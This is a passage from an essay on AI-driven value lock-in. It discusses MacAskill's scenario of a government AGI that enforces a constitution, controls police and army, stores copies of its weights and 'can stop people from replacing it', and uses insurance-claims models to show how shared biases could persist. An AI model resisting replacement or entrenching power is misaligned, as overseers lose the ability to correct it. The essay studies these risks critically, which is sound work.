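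MacAskill argues that people have struggled to control the distant future because they die, cannot fully determine their successors' values and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. A government with AGI might overcome these limits by training a system to understand and enforce a constitution, giving it control of the police and army, and storing copies of its weights in several places. As later versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check whether they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about what the American constitution means.

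A claims department can run a small version of this check by approving new models only if they agree with the retired assessors. But the department has less power than MacAskill's imagined system, which can stop people from replacing it. The department's check does not bind courts or rival insurers.

MacAskill also worries about the loss of generational change. If moral progress depends on new people forming their own views, a society that designs its successors, which would mostly be AI systems, might lose that source of progress by giving them its current morality. The newcomers who entered scientific fields after a star scientist's death are only an analogy, because they brought new research methods rather than new moral values.

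Lock-in could happen in stages. A world government might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On a smaller scale, the supplier of a dominant claims model might persuade regulators to treat its valuations as the standard, then use them to train new assessors. This resembles the lobbying around legal software that Crootof fears, but courts and legislatures could still intervene.

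MacAskill is not confident that these events will happen, but considers it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have lasting effects. He argues convincingly that digital storage removes one obstacle to permanence. His argument gives less reason to expect an ordinary captured rule to last, because a stored file has no effect unless people keep using it. His examples mostly involve powerful people who want to preserve their values, while an outdated rule about neck injuries may survive only because nobody has looked at it.

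### What could break the chain

The most obvious obstacle to lasting lock-in is that models are replaced quickly. Most commercial expert systems from the 1980s fell into disuse within about five years, and suppliers now withdraw language models while customers still depend on them. However, a shared bias could outlast any single product if developers train each model on its predecessor's answers or buy examples from the same experts.

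Competition can expose costly errors. Suppose the insurers' shared model wrongly approves repairs at garages that overcharge, adding $50 to the average cost of a policy. An insurer that corrected the mistake could cut its price by $40, attract customers and still keep $10 per policy. This works only if an insurer can train or buy a different model and customers can easily switch. MacAskill regards competition among people, companies and countries as a historical source of change, so a global concentration of power would make lock-in more likely.

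Competition gives much less protection to people who cannot take their business elsewhere. Someone hurt by another driver usually claims against that driver's insurer, which they did not choose. Low injury payments may even benefit the insurer's own customers by making their policies cheaper. The $4,000 limit could therefore survive in a competitive market, and claimants would need lawyers, courts or legislators to challenge it.

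Models may also learn without experts' answers. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking and AI capabilities that do not come from people among the forces that work against lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are. A model trained on medical records could correct a belief about recovery times that every assessor shared, but only if the old rule had not distorted the records. If insurers stopped following claimants' recovery after four weeks, the records would not show that many were still in pain at six weeks.

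For a norm, such as how much to pay for a week of pain, a model could work out what different moral principles imply or predict what a jury would award. Somebody would still have to decide which the insurer should follow. If people also give that decision to a model and cannot take it back, the fourth step becomes much more plausible.
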